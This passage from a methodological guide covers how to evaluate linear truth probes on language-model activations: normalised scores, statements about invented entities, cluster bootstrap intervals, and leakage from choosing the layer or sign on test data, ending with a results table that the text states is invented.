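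The share is unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. On questions about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, and logistic regression had a share of −0.93. On another dataset, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, its share was 0.90. The AUROCs calculated from these shares are about 0.85 and 0.84. Readers need the raw AUROC, the floor and the ceiling to see that these results are nearly the same.

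A normalised score can still show something that the raw score hides. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity that they needed to compute. On a new kind of data, the probe's share of the best possible score rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. Its raw score (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could be mistaken for a sign that the representation had got worse, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

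### Statements that are neither true nor false

These measures usually assume that every statement is either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third kind, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names by imitating the spelling of real ones, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist. Since no model can have learned anything about these places, the researchers label the statements "neither". They make up 1,752 of the 7,252 statements in the city dataset.

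The study tested 16 models on three datasets. It trained three kinds of binary probe, including the mass-mean probe and TTPD, on true and false statements, and let them abstain. It used a separate set of labelled statements to determine which scores were typical of each label, so that the correct label would be included at least 90% of the time. A statement counted as "neither" if its score was typical of both labels or of neither.

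The probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. On Llama-3-8B, the mass-mean probe separated real true and false statements about cities well, but it also gave most of the invented ones scores typical of one label. An AUROC computed on the true and false statements alone would have shown only the good separation.

The study concludes that the probes rely on spurious proxies. That is possible, but a linear probe has to give every activation some score, and nothing in its training pushes the scores of unfamiliar statements towards the middle. It's also debatable whether a claim about a city that doesn't exist is "neither" or false. The result is stronger evidence against reading a probe's score as the model's confidence, because the score can be extreme when the model has no relevant knowledge.

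The study's own probe learned from all three labels and had a higher average MCC than the binary ones. But invented names may be a shortcut for the third label, because a classifier trained on examples could learn to recognise unfamiliar strings. The paper acknowledges that its invented statements need further validation. Real claims from after a model's training cutoff would be a useful alternative.

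### Uncertainty when entities recur

Ten statements about Lima are not ten independent tests if the probe tends to be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. For N statements with m per entity, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes (right or wrong) for statements about the same entity,

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 statements, 10 per entity and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. If the accuracy is 0.80, the 95% interval is about ±0.06, whereas treating the statements as independent would give ±0.025. Counting only groups, as Baygin and colleagues do with patients, corresponds to ρ = 1.

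The formula applies to averages such as accuracy. For AUROC and most other measures, researchers can resample by entity, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. List the entities in the test set.
2. Draw the same number of entities at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Include every statement about each drawn entity, as many times as the entity was drawn.
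4. Compute the AUROC of the probe, that of the baseline, and the difference between them.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Mishra and colleagues resample whole facts, keeping each fact's correct and wrong answers together. With 100 test facts, an AUROC of 0.733 had an interval from 0.67 to 0.79. They argue that treating the two answers as independent would make the intervals too narrow. That is true if a probe tends to get both answers right or both wrong. But if a familiar subject raises both scores, the effects on the AUROC partly cancel, and assuming independence would make the interval too wide.

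The resampling unit should match the claim. A claim about new topics requires resampling topics, but with only six topics the bootstrap interval is unreliable, however many statements each contains. The spread between cross-validation folds is not a substitute because the folds share much of their training data, as Baygin and colleagues point out. The bootstrap also leaves out the variation from training the probe on different statements.

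### Choosing the layer or the sign on test data

Suppose the activations contain no information about truth. With 100 true and 100 false test statements, the AUROC at any one layer varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the results at 32 layers were independent, the highest AUROC would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so picking the best layer still inflates the AUROC, but usually by less.

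In their main analysis, Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and writing style using the same statements they used for the score. The average AUROC was 0.095 lower on the three other styles than on textbook prose. When they chose the layer using only textbook statements, the drop was 0.160, so choosing it on the test data had hidden about 40% of the loss. The drop between two exam collections was 0.21.

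Choosing the sign on test data can do more damage. Some methods find a direction without labels, so a researcher has to decide which end means "true". If that decision depends on the test labels, no AUROC can fall below 0.50, and a probe that ranks negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of 0.10, is reported at 0.90. Mallen and colleagues fixed the sign on the training distribution. They also scored 10 million random directions, with signs fixed the same way, because earlier work had found that some random probes did well when only their sign was chosen.

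They also chose the layer without using data from the new setting. They took the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's lead over chance, measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, they would take the first layer that reached 0.88.

Nested validation separates these choices from the final score. An outer loop holds out one group of statements, such as a topic. An inner loop splits the remaining topics again to choose the layer, penalty, sign and threshold. The researcher then trains a probe with these settings on all the other topics and scores it once on the held-out one. This repeats until every topic has been held out.

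With five outer folds, four inner folds and 96 combinations of layer and penalty, nested cross-validation requires training 5 × (4 × 96 + 1) = 1,925 probes. This is practical for linear probes because the language model computes the activations only once. The result describes the whole procedure rather than any single probe, since different outer folds may select different layers. Nesting has little benefit if the researcher fixes every setting in advance and has a large untouched test set.

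The inner split should resemble the final test. Textbook statements alone were a poor guide to which layer would work on clinical notes. A researcher who wants a probe to work on new topics should choose the layer that performs best on topics left out of the inner training data.

### A specimen results table

The figures below are invented. The data contain 200 cities, 200 companies and 200 chemical compounds, each with one true and one false statement. Brackets show 95% intervals from resampling entities. The layer and cut-off are chosen using an inner split of the training data.

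| Held out | Tested on | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Pairs in the right order | Accuracy at the training cut-off | False statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cities | 0.52 [0.46, 0.58] | 0.92 [0.89, 0.95] | 0.95 | 0.84 | 64% |
| Topic | Companies | 0.61 [0.55, 0.67] | 0.86 [0.82, 0.90] | 0.90 | 0.68 | 44% |
| Topic | Compounds | 0.55 [0.49, 0.61] | 0.76 [0.71, 0.81] | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26% |
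| Topic | Average of the three | 0.56 [0.53, 0.59] | 0.85 [0.82, 0.87] | 0.88 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Topic | All three, pooled | 0.54 [0.51, 0.57] | 0.81 [0.79, 0.83] | 0.88 | 0.73 | 33% |
| Random pairs | All three, pooled | 0.63 [0.60, 0.66] | 0.93 [0.91, 0.95] | 0.96 | 0.85 | 67% |

The last column gives the share of false statements caught when the monitor flags 5% of the true statements in that row's test data.

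The probe beats the text-only baseline on every topic, so telltale words alone don't explain its scores. It ranks statements about companies well, but its accuracy on them is only 0.68 because it gives nearly all of them high scores and calls too many true. This shift also pulls the pooled AUROC below the average AUROC for the three topics. The last row, where the training and test data share topics, would have been the most flattering to report alone. The intervals apply to new entities within these three topics. The table contains only three independent cases for judging how the probe performs on topics in general.
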